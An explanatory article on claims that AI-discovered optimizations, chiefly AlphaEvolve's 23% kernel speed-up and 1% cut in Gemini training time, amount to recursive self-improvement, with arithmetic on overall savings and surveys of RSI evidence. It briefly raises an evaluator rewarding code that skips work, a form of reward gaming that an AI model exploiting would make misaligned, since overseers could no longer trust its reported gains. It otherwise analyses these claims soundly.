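# Developer claims that AI-discovered optimizations mark the start of recursive self-improvement

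## What recursive self-improvement means and how to read a speed-up

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements to AI development make later improvements easier or faster. For decades people could only speculate about it, but since 2025 AI developers have had concrete results to cite. Their models have found changes to code, hardware and settings that get the same work done with less time or computing power, and engineers have used some of these AI-discovered optimizations to build the next models. The best-known case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that the company credits with a 1% cut in the time needed to train its Gemini models. Some developers describe such results as early recursive self-improvement. Whether they are right depends partly on what the phrase means and partly on simple arithmetic.

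### From Good's argument to present definitions

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

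Good's argument rests mainly on the assumption that a machine already surpasses people at everything, including machine design. The systems in the cases since 2025 do well at only one narrow part of machine design, and Good's argument doesn't settle whether that is enough to start recursive self-improvement.

Later writers made the idea more precise. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement in the 2000s as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at tasks. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite helps. The systems behind the recent claims try a change and measure the result instead of proving that it will help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*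 (2026) notes that Good's idea only needs a feedback process in technological development. That process can extend beyond a single program, and in industry it runs through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centers together.

Companies now define recursive self-improvement (RSI) in very different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from mid-2026, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a much broader definition, in which AI helps with AI research, which yields better AI, which helps more. It describes weak loops of this sort as "arguably already at play", with examples as modest as automated tuning of training settings. It also lists AlphaEvolve as a form of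 algorithmic self-improvement, while conceding that nobody understands the dynamics well. OpenAI has qualified the term, writing in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely (Fortune, 2026). The same code speed-up can therefore meet one company's definition of RSI and fall far short of another's.

A developer may be making one of three claims. The contribution claim, the weakest, is that an AI system improved something people use to build AI. The feedback claim adds that the AI that benefited then made further improvements more easily as a result. The acceleration claim adds that each round of improvement was faster or larger than the last.

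A weaker claim can be true when a stronger one is false. There is a contribution but no feedback if a company spends the computing power it saved on serving customers, and feedback can occur without acceleration if every model helps to build the next but the easy gains run out. Developers sometimes make the acceleration claim as a forecast. In a November 2026 presentation to investors, transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that Claude would come to discover efficiency gains by itself, so that their number would "grow faster and faster". Evidence that Claude has already found one such gain would not establish the company's forecast.

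### What engineers speed up

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. In a training run, a program gives the model some text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. Once trained, a model can do other jobs, such as proposing new code inside a discovery system. The model that such a system uses is called its base model.

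During a training run, AI chips spend much of their time on a few heavy operations, especially matrix multiplication (multiplying large grids of numbers). A kernel is a small program that performs one of these operations on the chip. Its author decides how to cut the grids into blocks, which blocks to keep in the chip's fastest memory and in what order to process them. These choices can greatly change the running time, but they don't change the answer, apart from rounding. Kernels suit automated search because a second program can check the answer, time the run and return a score without a human judge.

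A faster kernel saves computing time, but it makes the resulting model more capable only if the company uses the saved time to improve it. Brown's presentation expresses such savings as "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 4, a company can train a model with 25 units of computing power where it once needed 100, or use the full 100 to train a model that would previously have taken 400. A 1% saving is a multiplier of about 1.01.

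### From a local speed-up to an overall saving

Announcements often lead with the local speed-up, the gain on the one component that the system optimized. What matters for the pace of AI development is the overall saving, and a short formula connects the two. Suppose a component takes a share *p* of the total time, and an optimization makes it run *s* times as fast. The component now takes *p*/*s*, and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The new total is 1 − *p* + *p*/*s*, so

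**overall saving = *p*(1 − 1/*s*)**

Take an invented case in which a kernel accounts for 10% of a training run and a discovery system doubles its speed. The saving is 0.10 × (1 − 1/2), or 5%. Making the kernel ten times as fast saves 9%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would save only 10%, because the other 90% of the work remains. The saving can approach *p* but can never exceed it. Some more invented figures show how poor a guide the local number is:

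| Share of total time (*p*) | Local speed-up (*s*) | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2× | 5% |
| 10% | 10× | 9% |
| 2% | 20× | 1.9% |
| 60% | 1.2× | 10% |

The twentyfold speed-up in the third row sounds more impressive, but it provides about a fifth of the benefit of the modest speed-up in the row below.

The formula also works backwards. If a developer reports that a kernel runs three times as fast and that training takes 2% less time, the kernel must have taken about 3% of the original run. The formula also shows that repeatedly speeding up the same component by the same factor saves less time each round. Halving the running time of the 10% kernel saves 5% of the original training time, halving it again saves another 2.5%, and a third halving saves 1.25%. To keep saving time at the same rate, the system has to keep finding new components worth speeding up.

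The real saving can be smaller than the formula gives. The formula holds only if the parts of the work run one after another. In a data center, chips often calculate while data is still moving between them, so a faster kernel may just wait longer for its data. The saving is also a smaller share of the total if "total" means all of a company's computing rather than one training run, because the company also uses its chips to run experiments and serve customers. If final training runs used a fifth of the company's computing power (again an invented figure), a 5% saving on those runs would free 1% of the company's total.

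A speed-up also depends on the baseline, the earlier version it is measured against, since slow code is easy to improve. Measuring the whole job is safer than estimating the overall speed-up by multiplying shares. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), which tests how well AI agents speed up training and inference systems, does this with a fixed workload, fixed hardware, a reference version that others can reproduce, and an independent verifier.

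Chance is a less obvious problem. A discovery system may time hundreds of candidates and keep the best, and timings vary from run to run. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated how much apparent improvement chance produces when no candidate is better than the starting point. A loop that tries 99 candidates and accepts each one that beats the current best score will accept about four "improvements" on average. The final score will beat the starting score by about two and a half standard deviations of the measurement noise. The calculation assumes independent errors, which real systems only approximate. Timing the winner again, on runs that played no part in choosing it, is an easy remedy.

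### Improving an output and improving the improver

In a typical discovery system, a person supplies a starting program, such as a kernel, and an automated evaluator that scores candidates. The base model reads the current best version and proposes a change. The evaluator runs and scores the result, the system stores the good candidates, and the cycle repeats. After a thousand rounds the kernel may be much faster, but the base model, the evaluator and the rules for choosing what to try next have not changed, so the system would do no better on a different kernel than it did on the first.

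Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of this as

X<sub>k+1</sub> = I<sub>k</sub>(X<sub>k</sub>; Φ<sub>k</sub>)

where X is the thing under improvement, Φ is the feedback on it, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. If I stays the same from round to round, the process is optimization, however long it lasts. Recursion in the strict sense requires I to get better too.

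Researchers do not always reserve the label for that case. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites an AI agent's stored skills and memory rules after failures. The system raised Claude Opus 5's success rate on a set of retail tasks from 72.4% to 87.9%. The paper offers it as a foundation for recursive self-improvement, but states that both the base model and the update procedure remain fixed.

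A further step is to improve the research agent itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that systems which speed up training leave the efficiency of their own research process unchanged. Their system, AIDE², has one agent rewrite another's code and keeps a rewrite only if the new version scores higher on a set of AI research tasks at the same cost. It accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites over eight days, and the rewritten agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

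By the calculation above, 99 worthless proposals would yield about four acceptances. Two further complete runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, so the number accepted is weak evidence. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection, which is much better evidence.

But the agent that did the rewriting never changed during the run. To test whether the improved agent was also a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues gave it the rewriting job and compared it with the production agent in the same role. With three runs each from the same start, the two agents ended at 0.780 and 0.782, which the researchers call inconclusive. AIDE² produced a better research agent, but it is still unknown whether that agent is better at producing the next one.

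Even with a fixed search procedure, feedback can still occur indirectly. A faster kernel makes the next training run cheaper, the company puts the savings into a stronger base model, and that model powers a better discovery system. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a sensible test for this, called "recursive gain". The successor system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement then requires such gains to continue over a sequence of systems.

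A 1% saving could pass the test at a single step and still be far too small to matter, because each step in the chain passes on only part of the gain. Forecasters try to use one number, the returns parameter *r*, to describe how much later research benefits from earlier gains.

### What published studies have established

The criteria have become stricter as more researchers have adopted the term. In their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Wen and colleagues define the goal as turning a system's gains into a greater ability to produce further gains, and they hold that repeated optimization alone does not show this. They ask separately whether task performance rose, whether the system retained the gains, and whether the update procedure improved. To answer the last question, they propose comparing an earlier and a later improver that start from the same state with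 the same budget.

Such a test is necessary because rising scores can mislead. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, any improver gains 0.1 from state A and 0.8 from state B. If an early improver worked on A and a later one worked on B, the later one would look much better, though the two are equally good.

Few studies run the test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver and 23 offered a related comparison, but only four started the original and updated improvers from identical material with matched budgets. An AI assistant did much of the coding for the audit and made a fair number of mistakes, but an independent coder reviewed these comparisons. One of the four, a system called MetaRSI, is a good example of positive evidence. Its original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of the system,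 and its updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. To show acceleration, researchers would have to repeat such comparisons over many rounds, find that the improver's advantage grows, and account for all the resources used.

Wu, Wen and colleagues conclude that existing studies show systems retaining useful changes and, in limited settings, getting better at producing further ones. The studies do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The contribution claim therefore has plenty of support, the feedback claim has some support from small experiments, and the acceleration claim has no solid demonstration yet.

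That verdict covers only published research. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in a survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator. They add that outsiders can see work inside the leading companies only through what those companies choose to publish. The academic literature would look the same whether a developer had much stronger evidence of acceleration than any of these studies or none at all.

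## AlphaEvolve and the 1% cut in Gemini's training time

Only about a page of what Google DeepMind published when it announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025, concerns Gemini's training time. The launch post, *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025), credits the system with speeding up one kernel by 23%, which cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the company's main family of language models. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write code, so the post lists "training the large language models underlying AlphaEvolve itself" among the system's uses. The accompanying white paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), explains how the system works and where the 1% cut came from.

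### How the system searches

An engineer starts the process by describing the problem in ordinary language, writing a first program, and marking the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The first program has to run, but it can be very crude, with functions that just return a constant. The engineer also writes the automated evaluator, which can give each candidate more than one score. The evaluator can be very simple for a mathematical puzzle, but it may have to train and test a whole model for a machine learning problem.

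AlphaEvolve then runs a loop. It takes one program from its database as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code, their scores and some instructions. A Gemini model returns edits, each specifying lines to remove and their replacements. The system applies the edits to the parent, runs the resulting program through the evaluator, and stores it in the database with its score. Later prompts draw on that database, so each round can build on good ideas from earlier ones.

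AlphaEvolve uses two models to propose code changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies many ideas, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally adds a better one. A single task can involve hundreds or thousands of proposed changes, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

Most of these proposals can be bad without doing any harm, because the evaluator can try candidates on small, easy tests first and reserve longer computations for the promising ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. Unlike mutations in nature, these are not random, because the prompt includes earlier programs that did well and the model was trained on a great deal of code. A search that always builds on the current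 leader can easily get stuck, so the database also keeps good programs of different types and lets separate populations develop side by side.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, a 2023 system named FunSearch, worked the same way on a smaller scale. It evolved 10 to 20 lines of code at a time, drew millions of samples from a small language model, and needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve handles hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. It can also run tests for hours on AI chips, and it needed those chips to time Gemini's kernels.

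Novikov and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On a mathematical problem about matrices, the results got worse when they used only a small language model, and when every prompt went back to the original program instead of building on earlier attempts. The model-size result matters for recursive self-improvement because a feedback loop through Gemini requires better Gemini models to make AlphaEvolve better. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one comparison between a small model and a mixture that includes a larger one, on a task that has little in common with tuning kernels.

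### Cutting a multiplication into tiles

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by rewriting a rule for choosing block sizes, without redesigning Gemini or finding a new way to train it.

The matrices in a language model are too large to fit in the small, fast memory beside a chip's arithmetic units, so a kernel cuts them into rectangular blocks called tiles. It loads a tile from each matrix, multiplies the two, adds the product to a running total for one tile of the answer, and repeats with the next pair. A tiling heuristic is a rule for choosing the tile dimensions for a given pair of matrices.

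A hypothetical example shows why tile size matters. Suppose both matrices are 4,096 numbers on a side and the kernel uses 128-by-128 tiles. Each input tile contributes to 32 tiles of the answer, so the kernel has to fetch every number 32 times. With 256-by-256 tiles, it fetches every number only 16 times, which halves the traffic from slow memory. But the three tiles in use now hold about 197,000 numbers instead of 49,000, and they may no longer fit in fast memory. Larger tiles can also fit the matrices badly. If one matrix has 4,100 rows, the larger tiles leave a seventeenth row of tiles with only four rows of real data.

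According to Novikov and colleagues, an engineer choosing a tile size for a real chip also has to know which shapes the chip's multiplication unit handles best, how much memory the neighboring operations need, which extra operations the kernel performs, and how the compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) behaves. These factors interact, so a tile size that works well for one pair of matrices can work poorly for another.

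Engineers usually deal with this in one of two ways. They can have a program try many tile sizes and keep the fastest, but they must repeat the search whenever the matrices change shape, which interrupts research. Or they can write a heuristic by hand that covers every shape, which takes a long time and deep knowledge of the hardware. Google already had a heuristic written by experts for an important matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, and it used AlphaEvolve to look for a better one.

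The evaluator timed the kernel with each candidate heuristic on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google collected the matrix shapes automatically from people who used the kernel, so the test cases were realistic. Half of the shapes guided the search, and the researchers held back the other half to test whether the finished heuristic also worked on shapes that hadn't been used to choose it. Such a test would catch a heuristic that worked well only on the shapes used in the search. It also gives some protection against picking a heuristic because it had the luckiest timing out of many. It does not show how well the heuristic would do on a different chip or kernel, since both halves came from the same source.

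An evaluator that rewards speed can give a high score to a program that is fast because it skips some of the work. That could not happen here because AlphaEvolve could change the tile sizes but not the mathematical operation. A bad proposal would slow the kernel down without changing what it calculated. Novikov and colleagues describe the kernel's correctness as maintained "by construction".

The result is still a form of tuning, and the researchers present it as a step toward "automating the manual tuning process". It is somewhat more general than usual, because an ordinary automatic tuner finds a setting for one case, while AlphaEvolve produced a rule that picks settings for matrices of any shape, including shapes nobody has timed.

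### What the two percentages imply

The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-designed one, and Google put it into production. Novikov and colleagues report a "corresponding 1% reduction" in Gemini's overall training time. They do not give the kernel's share of that time, but the formula for the overall saving makes it possible to estimate it. If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, then

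**0.01 = *p*(1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.187*p*, so *p* ≈ 5.3%**

"23% faster" sometimes means that the running time fell by 23%. In that case, the kernel's share of training time was 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Under either reading, the share was roughly a twentieth.

Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5% of Gemini's training time. If a 23% speed-up means that the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, a second such speed-up would save about 0.8% of the original training time, and a third about 0.7%.

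These estimates are rough, because "1%" is a rounded figure that could stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%:

| Meaning of "23%" | Kernel's share if the saving is exactly 1% | Kernel's share if the saving is 0.5% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel runs 1.23 times as fast | 5.3% | 2.7% to 8.0% |
| The kernel's running time falls by 23% | 4.3% | 2.2% to 6.5% |

The 23% is also less certain than it looks. It is an average, and the researchers do not explain how they weighted it or whether it covers only the shapes they had kept back. If they weighted every shape equally, but training spends most of its time on a few shapes for which the kernel became only 10% faster, the kernel's share of training time would be about 11%, twice the first estimate.

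It is also unclear how Google calculated the 1%. It may have compared full training runs, or it may have multiplied the kernel's speed-up by the kernel's share of training time. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulated gain from a separate change to job scheduling in Google's data centers. They do not describe a similar check on Gemini's training time, and they do not name the Gemini model or the chip generation.

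The baseline was respectable, since experts had designed it and Google was using it. A comparison with an exhaustive search over tile sizes would also have been useful, because it would have shown how close the new heuristic comes to the best possible choice of tiles, and therefore how much more speed a later version of AlphaEvolve could gain.

The saving still matters to Google. If a training run cost $100 million in computing (an invented figure), a 1% cut would save $1 million, and Google can save again on later runs that use the kernel. But the cut speeds up AI development only slightly, since a run that would have taken 100 days takes 99.

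### The matrix algorithm that did not save the 1%

Some readers mistakenly credited the 1% cut to a different and more famous AlphaEvolve result, a new method for multiplying small matrices. The two are easy to confuse because Google announced them on the same day and both concern matrix multiplication.

The standard way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that, applied twice, reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that searches for multiplication methods. AlphaEvolve improved that program over 15 successive edits, and the improved program found the new method.

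The video *AI Improves at Self-improving*, which appeared within days of the launch, may have added to the confusion. It explains that the 48-step method can speed up very large multiplications of the kind that AI systems need, shortly before turning to the 1%. Engineers can in theory apply the method to large matrices by treating them as 4×4 grids of smaller ones, but it may be of little practical use. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) points out that the method seems to require complex multiplications even when the matrices contain only real numbers. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the true count for real matrices would lie between 50 and 144. Davis stresses that he is not an expert, but if he is right, the method would be slower than Strassen's for the real-valued matrices that language models use.

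The tiling heuristic, by contrast, changes how the chip divides up the work but keeps the same multiplication method, so it needs no new mathematics. Google reported that an AI system did a job kernel engineers already knew how to do, somewhat better and much faster. That is a more modest result than if the 48-step method had produced the 1%, which would have shown an AI system making a mathematical discovery that then fed into the training of its successors.

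### Weeks or months of work in a few days

The engineering time saved may matter more than the computing time saved. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimizing a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, but the white paper gives the earlier figure as "several months". If the automated experiments took five days, they would be about four times as fast as three weeks of expert work, or about 24 times as fast as four months.

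Some early readers found this the more interesting result. Many possible optimizations are too small to justify months of an expert's time. If a search takes only days and needs little attention, those optimizations become worth trying, and they can add up. Ten kernels that each took as much training time as this one would account for a little over half of a training run, and a similar improvement to each would save about 10% in total. New chips also need new heuristics, so the benefit would recur with every generation of hardware. Novikov and colleagues mention this as one of their reasons for taking on the problem.

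The argument is sound but incomplete, because the formula for the overall saving also applies to people's time. If kernel tuning took 2% of the working hours spent developing a model (again an invented figure), doing it instantly would free at most 2% of those hours.

The comparison also leaves out some of the human work that AlphaEvolve's few days of experiments depended on, such as defining the problem, building the evaluator and checking the result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts put significant effort over many months into working out which goals and constraints would lead the system to valid solutions. Kernel tuning is probably easier to set up, because the goal is a shorter running time, which is simple to measure. Still, Google published neither the hours that engineers spent on preparation nor the amount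 of computing that the search used. Davis asked for this kind of information about both failed and successful attempts.

Novikov and colleagues write that saving engineers' time lets the engineers turn to "more strategic, higher-level optimization problems". If the engineers used that time to find further improvements to Gemini's training, then one AI-discovered optimization led to others through the engineers' work. That would be a real feedback effect, but Google has not reported any measurement of it.

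### How Google DeepMind described the feedback loop

Novikov and colleagues call the deployment "a novel instance" in which Gemini "optimizes its own training process". The Gemini 2.0 models inside AlphaEvolve were already finished, so the saving went to later training runs. "Its own" makes sense only if Gemini means the whole family of models. Near the end of the white paper, the researchers write more precisely that AlphaEvolve can make its own infrastructure and *future versions* of its base models more efficient.

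"AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery" calls the current gains "moderate" and estimates that each round of feedback takes months. A loop through Gemini could hardly be faster, because Google has to train a new model with the improved kernel and then install that model in AlphaEvolve before the system can benefit.

Even then, AlphaEvolve works better only if Google has used the saving to improve the model, for example through a slightly longer training run or more experiments. The white paper contains no evidence that the faster kernel made a later Gemini more capable, or that AlphaEvolve then found its next optimization more easily. The paper supports the contribution claim and describes how the feedback claim could become true.

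AlphaEvolve gets much better results than a Gemini model would alone, because it makes many attempts and keeps the best. As a natural next step, the researchers suggest training the next generation of models on those results, so that the models learn to produce similar work without the long search. This technique, called distillation, could matter much more than a faster kernel, since it would make the base model better rather than cheaper to train. In May 2025 it was still a proposal. *AI Improves at Self-improving* speculates that Google had already done it for Gemini 2.5 but gives no evidence.

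AlphaEvolve improves one part of its own search method. Besides evolving programs, it can evolve the instructions in its prompts. The language model suggests new instructions, and a separate database stores them as they evolve alongside the programs. When Novikov and colleagues switched this off on the matrix problem, the results got worse. So the "improver" is not completely fixed during a run, but people still write the evaluator and the rules for selecting programs, and the base model does not change.

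Matej Balog and Alexander Novikov, two of the system's lead developers, also discussed recursive self-improvement in *Google AlphaEvolve* (2025), a podcast episode released on launch day. The loop they described also took months, and people still chose the problems, designed the evaluators and interpreted the results.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI for science, has used bolder language about scientific discovery. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, an interviewer asked him whether scientific discovery would have a "fast takeoff" moment, a phrase that usually refers to a sudden, very rapid rise in AI capability. "I think we are living through the middle of it," he replied. He was speaking about AI speeding up research in fields such as biology, and the 1% cut in Gemini's training time did not come up in the interview.

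In an update a year after the launch, Kohli wrote of bringing "the power of self-improving algorithms" to more real-world problems. The phrase overstates what AlphaEvolve does, because the algorithms it improves, such as Google's matrix multiplication kernel, don't improve themselves. AlphaEvolve rewrites them, and it stops when its engineers end the run.

### The first replies

Much of the early coverage was less cautious than the white paper. VentureBeat's headline called AlphaEvolve "the Google AI that writes its own code". The technology writer Alberto Romero (2025) announced "the dawn of recursive AI" in the subtitle of *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself*. AlphaEvolve writes a lot of code, but people designed and built it. Both phrases blur the difference between improving a component and improving the system that makes the improvements.

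*AI Improves at Self-improving* also notes that AlphaEvolve could not yet create itself. The video is enthusiastic about the system and calls the shorter training time "yet another recursive loop". But it does not treat the result as confirmation that a fast takeoff is near, because AlphaEvolve can work only on problems that someone can supply an automated evaluator for.

Other skeptics pointed to the size of the saving. The website Live in the Future describes AlphaEvolve as the first self-improvement loop proven in production, but answers "Not yet" on whether it is recursive self-improvement, because a 1% cut in training time does not make AlphaEvolve fundamentally more capable with each round. The kernel's small share of the training run strengthens this good objection, since optimizing the kernel further cannot save much more. However, the site also mistakenly reasons that the saving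 makes Gemini, and therefore AlphaEvolve, faster. The 1% cut shortens Gemini's training but does not make the finished model answer prompts any faster.

The objection that a 1% cut is small applies to a single optimization. A long series of them across many parts of the training process might still add up to something large. The gains Google reported came from Gemini 2.0 models, and the company had already introduced Gemini 2.5 by the time of the announcement, so it was reasonable to expect later versions of AlphaEvolve to do better.

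Google DeepMind had been deploying AlphaEvolve's discoveries for about a year before it told the public. Some readers concluded that any gains to Gemini were already part of the progress outsiders had seen during that year, so people who forecast AI progress from past trends had partly counted them without knowing. On this view, the announcement helped explain recent progress but gave no reason by itself to expect faster progress the next year. It did show that outsiders may not learn about this kind of self-improvement until long after it begins.

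Critics also disputed how widely the method applies. Davis calls the range of problems that AlphaEvolve can address "remarkably narrow", and objects to a headline in *Nature* that described the system as general-purpose. Other critics argued that language models were already known to be able to improve code against a score, and that this reveals little about whether they can make discoveries when no score exists. Making the models cheaper to train will not give them that ability if they lack it.

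A narrow method may still be enough for recursive self-improvement, however, if AI development falls within its range. A good part of it does, because a computer can measure a kernel's running time, a program's memory use, or how well a small model predicts text after a given amount of training. Other parts are less suited to automatic testing. A company may have to train a full-sized model to find out whether a new idea still works at that scale, which costs far too much to do thousands of times. Deciding which ideas deserve such a test is even harder to turn into a score. The tiling heuristic was a nearly ideal problem for AlphaEvolve, with a fast test, a clear goal and no possibility of a wrong answer, so success there is weak evidence about the harder parts.

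Davis was more favorable about the savings inside Google than about the mathematics. He found the savings impressive, including the 1%, but said he could not evaluate them in depth, partly because Google had published too little information. Google put the new mathematical constructions in a public notebook, where anyone can check that a 48-step method multiplies two matrices. There is no comparable way to check the training time. Outside developers have since built open versions of the search method, such as OpenEvolve, so researchers can test whether this kind of search finds faster code in general. But they still cannot rerun Gemini's training with the old and new heuristics, so they have only Google's figure for that comparison.

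## AlphaEvolve in Google's data centers and chips, 2025 to 2026

The tiling heuristic was one of four engineering results in AlphaEvolve's white paper. The others concern how Google assigns jobs to machines, a circuit inside its TPU chips, and attention, a central operation in most language models. Google reported more results in May 2026. Many savings together would partly address the complaint that 1% is small, but only if each one improves on what Google would otherwise have used.

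### Stranded processors and memory

A Google system called Borg assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centers. Each job needs processor capacity and memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call that idle capacity "stranded."

Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to rewrite the function that ranks machines for each job. Let *c* be the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and let *m* be the same ratio for memory. AlphaEvolve found this function:

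**score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)**

Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and they grow quickly when the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. The first two terms give a mild preference to machines with more room. Take an invented job that needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free before the job | *c* | *m* | Score | Free after the job |
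|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 12 cores, 48 GB |
| B | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| C | 40 cores, 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 | 36 cores, 4 GB |

Machine C has the most free cores but gets by far the worst score, because the job would leave it with 36 free cores and almost no free memory.

The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers that replayed past workloads. The researchers tested the winning function on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google then deployed it across its fleet. Measurements after deployment confirmed the simulation results, showing that the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. A bad function could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg ranks only machines it has already found suitable. Google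 also considered a neural network trained by trial and error, but the short function performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

The scheduling function is AlphaEvolve's best-supported result at Google. The baseline was the function already in production, and engineers checked the gain on real machines. It may also save more computing than the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, because it applies to the whole fleet. If Gemini's training used a tenth of Google's computing (an illustrative figure), the 1% cut would save 0.1% of the total, a seventh of what the scheduling function recovers.

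But the fleet also runs Google's other services, and the function is based only on processors and memory, so it's unclear how much of the recovered capacity went to AI development. Further progress also has a firm limit, because no scheduling function can recover more capacity than is stranded.

### A circuit with fewer bits

Chip designers describe a circuit in a programming language such as Verilog, and software called a synthesis tool turns the description into a layout of logic gates. Every bit the circuit carries needs wires and gates, which take up space and use power. Designers can remove bits that can never affect the answer.

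AlphaEvolve found unneeded bits in an already heavily optimized arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly without them, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis tools later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been just as small and efficient without AlphaEvolve. They give no figure for the space or power saved. They reasonably argue that making such changes early, in code that designers can read, is useful, but they do not estimate how much of the designers' time this saves. Gemini did change a part of the hardware that trains its successors, which supports the contribution claim, but the overall saving may have been close to zero.

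### A faster attention kernel

A language model uses attention to relate each word in a text to the others. Google's engineers write the attention kernel in fairly readable code, and a compiler named XLA translates it into detailed instructions for a particular chip. AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's output directly, making the kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and outputs 15% faster.

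These edits, unlike a change of tile size, could have changed the computed result, so the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Experts also checked that the final version was correct for every possible input.

The baseline was compiler-generated code for one configuration of one model, running on GPUs (the chips that most other AI companies use). That code was already good, but a compiler has to handle many different programs, so a long search devoted to one program can often improve on the compiler's output. The model was serving users, so the result would not have shortened a training run.

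The 32% speed-up applies only to the kernel, and Google did not publish the overall saving. If the kernel took a fifth of the model's running time (a share made up for illustration), the total running time would fall by 0.2 × (1 − 1/1.32), or about 5%. Novikov and colleagues do not report deploying the faster code. They describe building such optimizations into the compiler as a future possibility.

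### The May 2026 update

On May 7, 2026, a year after AlphaEvolve's launch, Novikov and colleagues wrote that it had moved from pilot tests to "a core component of our infrastructure", and that Google now used it regularly in designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chips. He called this the latest example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

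The loop that Dean describes exists, since Google trains Gemini on TPUs and Gemini now helps design new ones. But it is unclear from the update whether he meant the 2025 circuit or a newer one. "Counterintuitive" would be a strange word for the 2025 change, which the white paper calls "a simple code rewrite". If he meant a newer circuit, Google has not published what it saves. In either case, each cycle of the loop is slow, because designing a chip often takes years.

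The update's other claims about Google's infrastructure include figures. Two of these claims closely match results in detailed papers, and the update includes thanks to researchers from each paper.

One concerns caches, the small, fast memories where a processor keeps data it is likely to need again. A cache replacement policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. According to the update, AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, where people had previously needed months. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on AlphaEvolve that found such a policy for recorded Google workloads in two days. The policy let a processor complete 8.2% more instructions per clock cycle than a simple standard policy did, compared with 2.9% more for the best earlier design.

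That processor was simulated, so the result does not show any saving on Google's machines. The competition was also weak on Google's workloads, which have very different patterns of memory use from the field's usual benchmark. The policy that held the record on that benchmark did 9.5% worse than the simple one on Google's workloads. On the usual benchmark, where experts have competed for years, ArchAgent needed 18 days to gain about one percentage point. That was still three to five times as fast as human designers, by their own estimates of how long their policies took.

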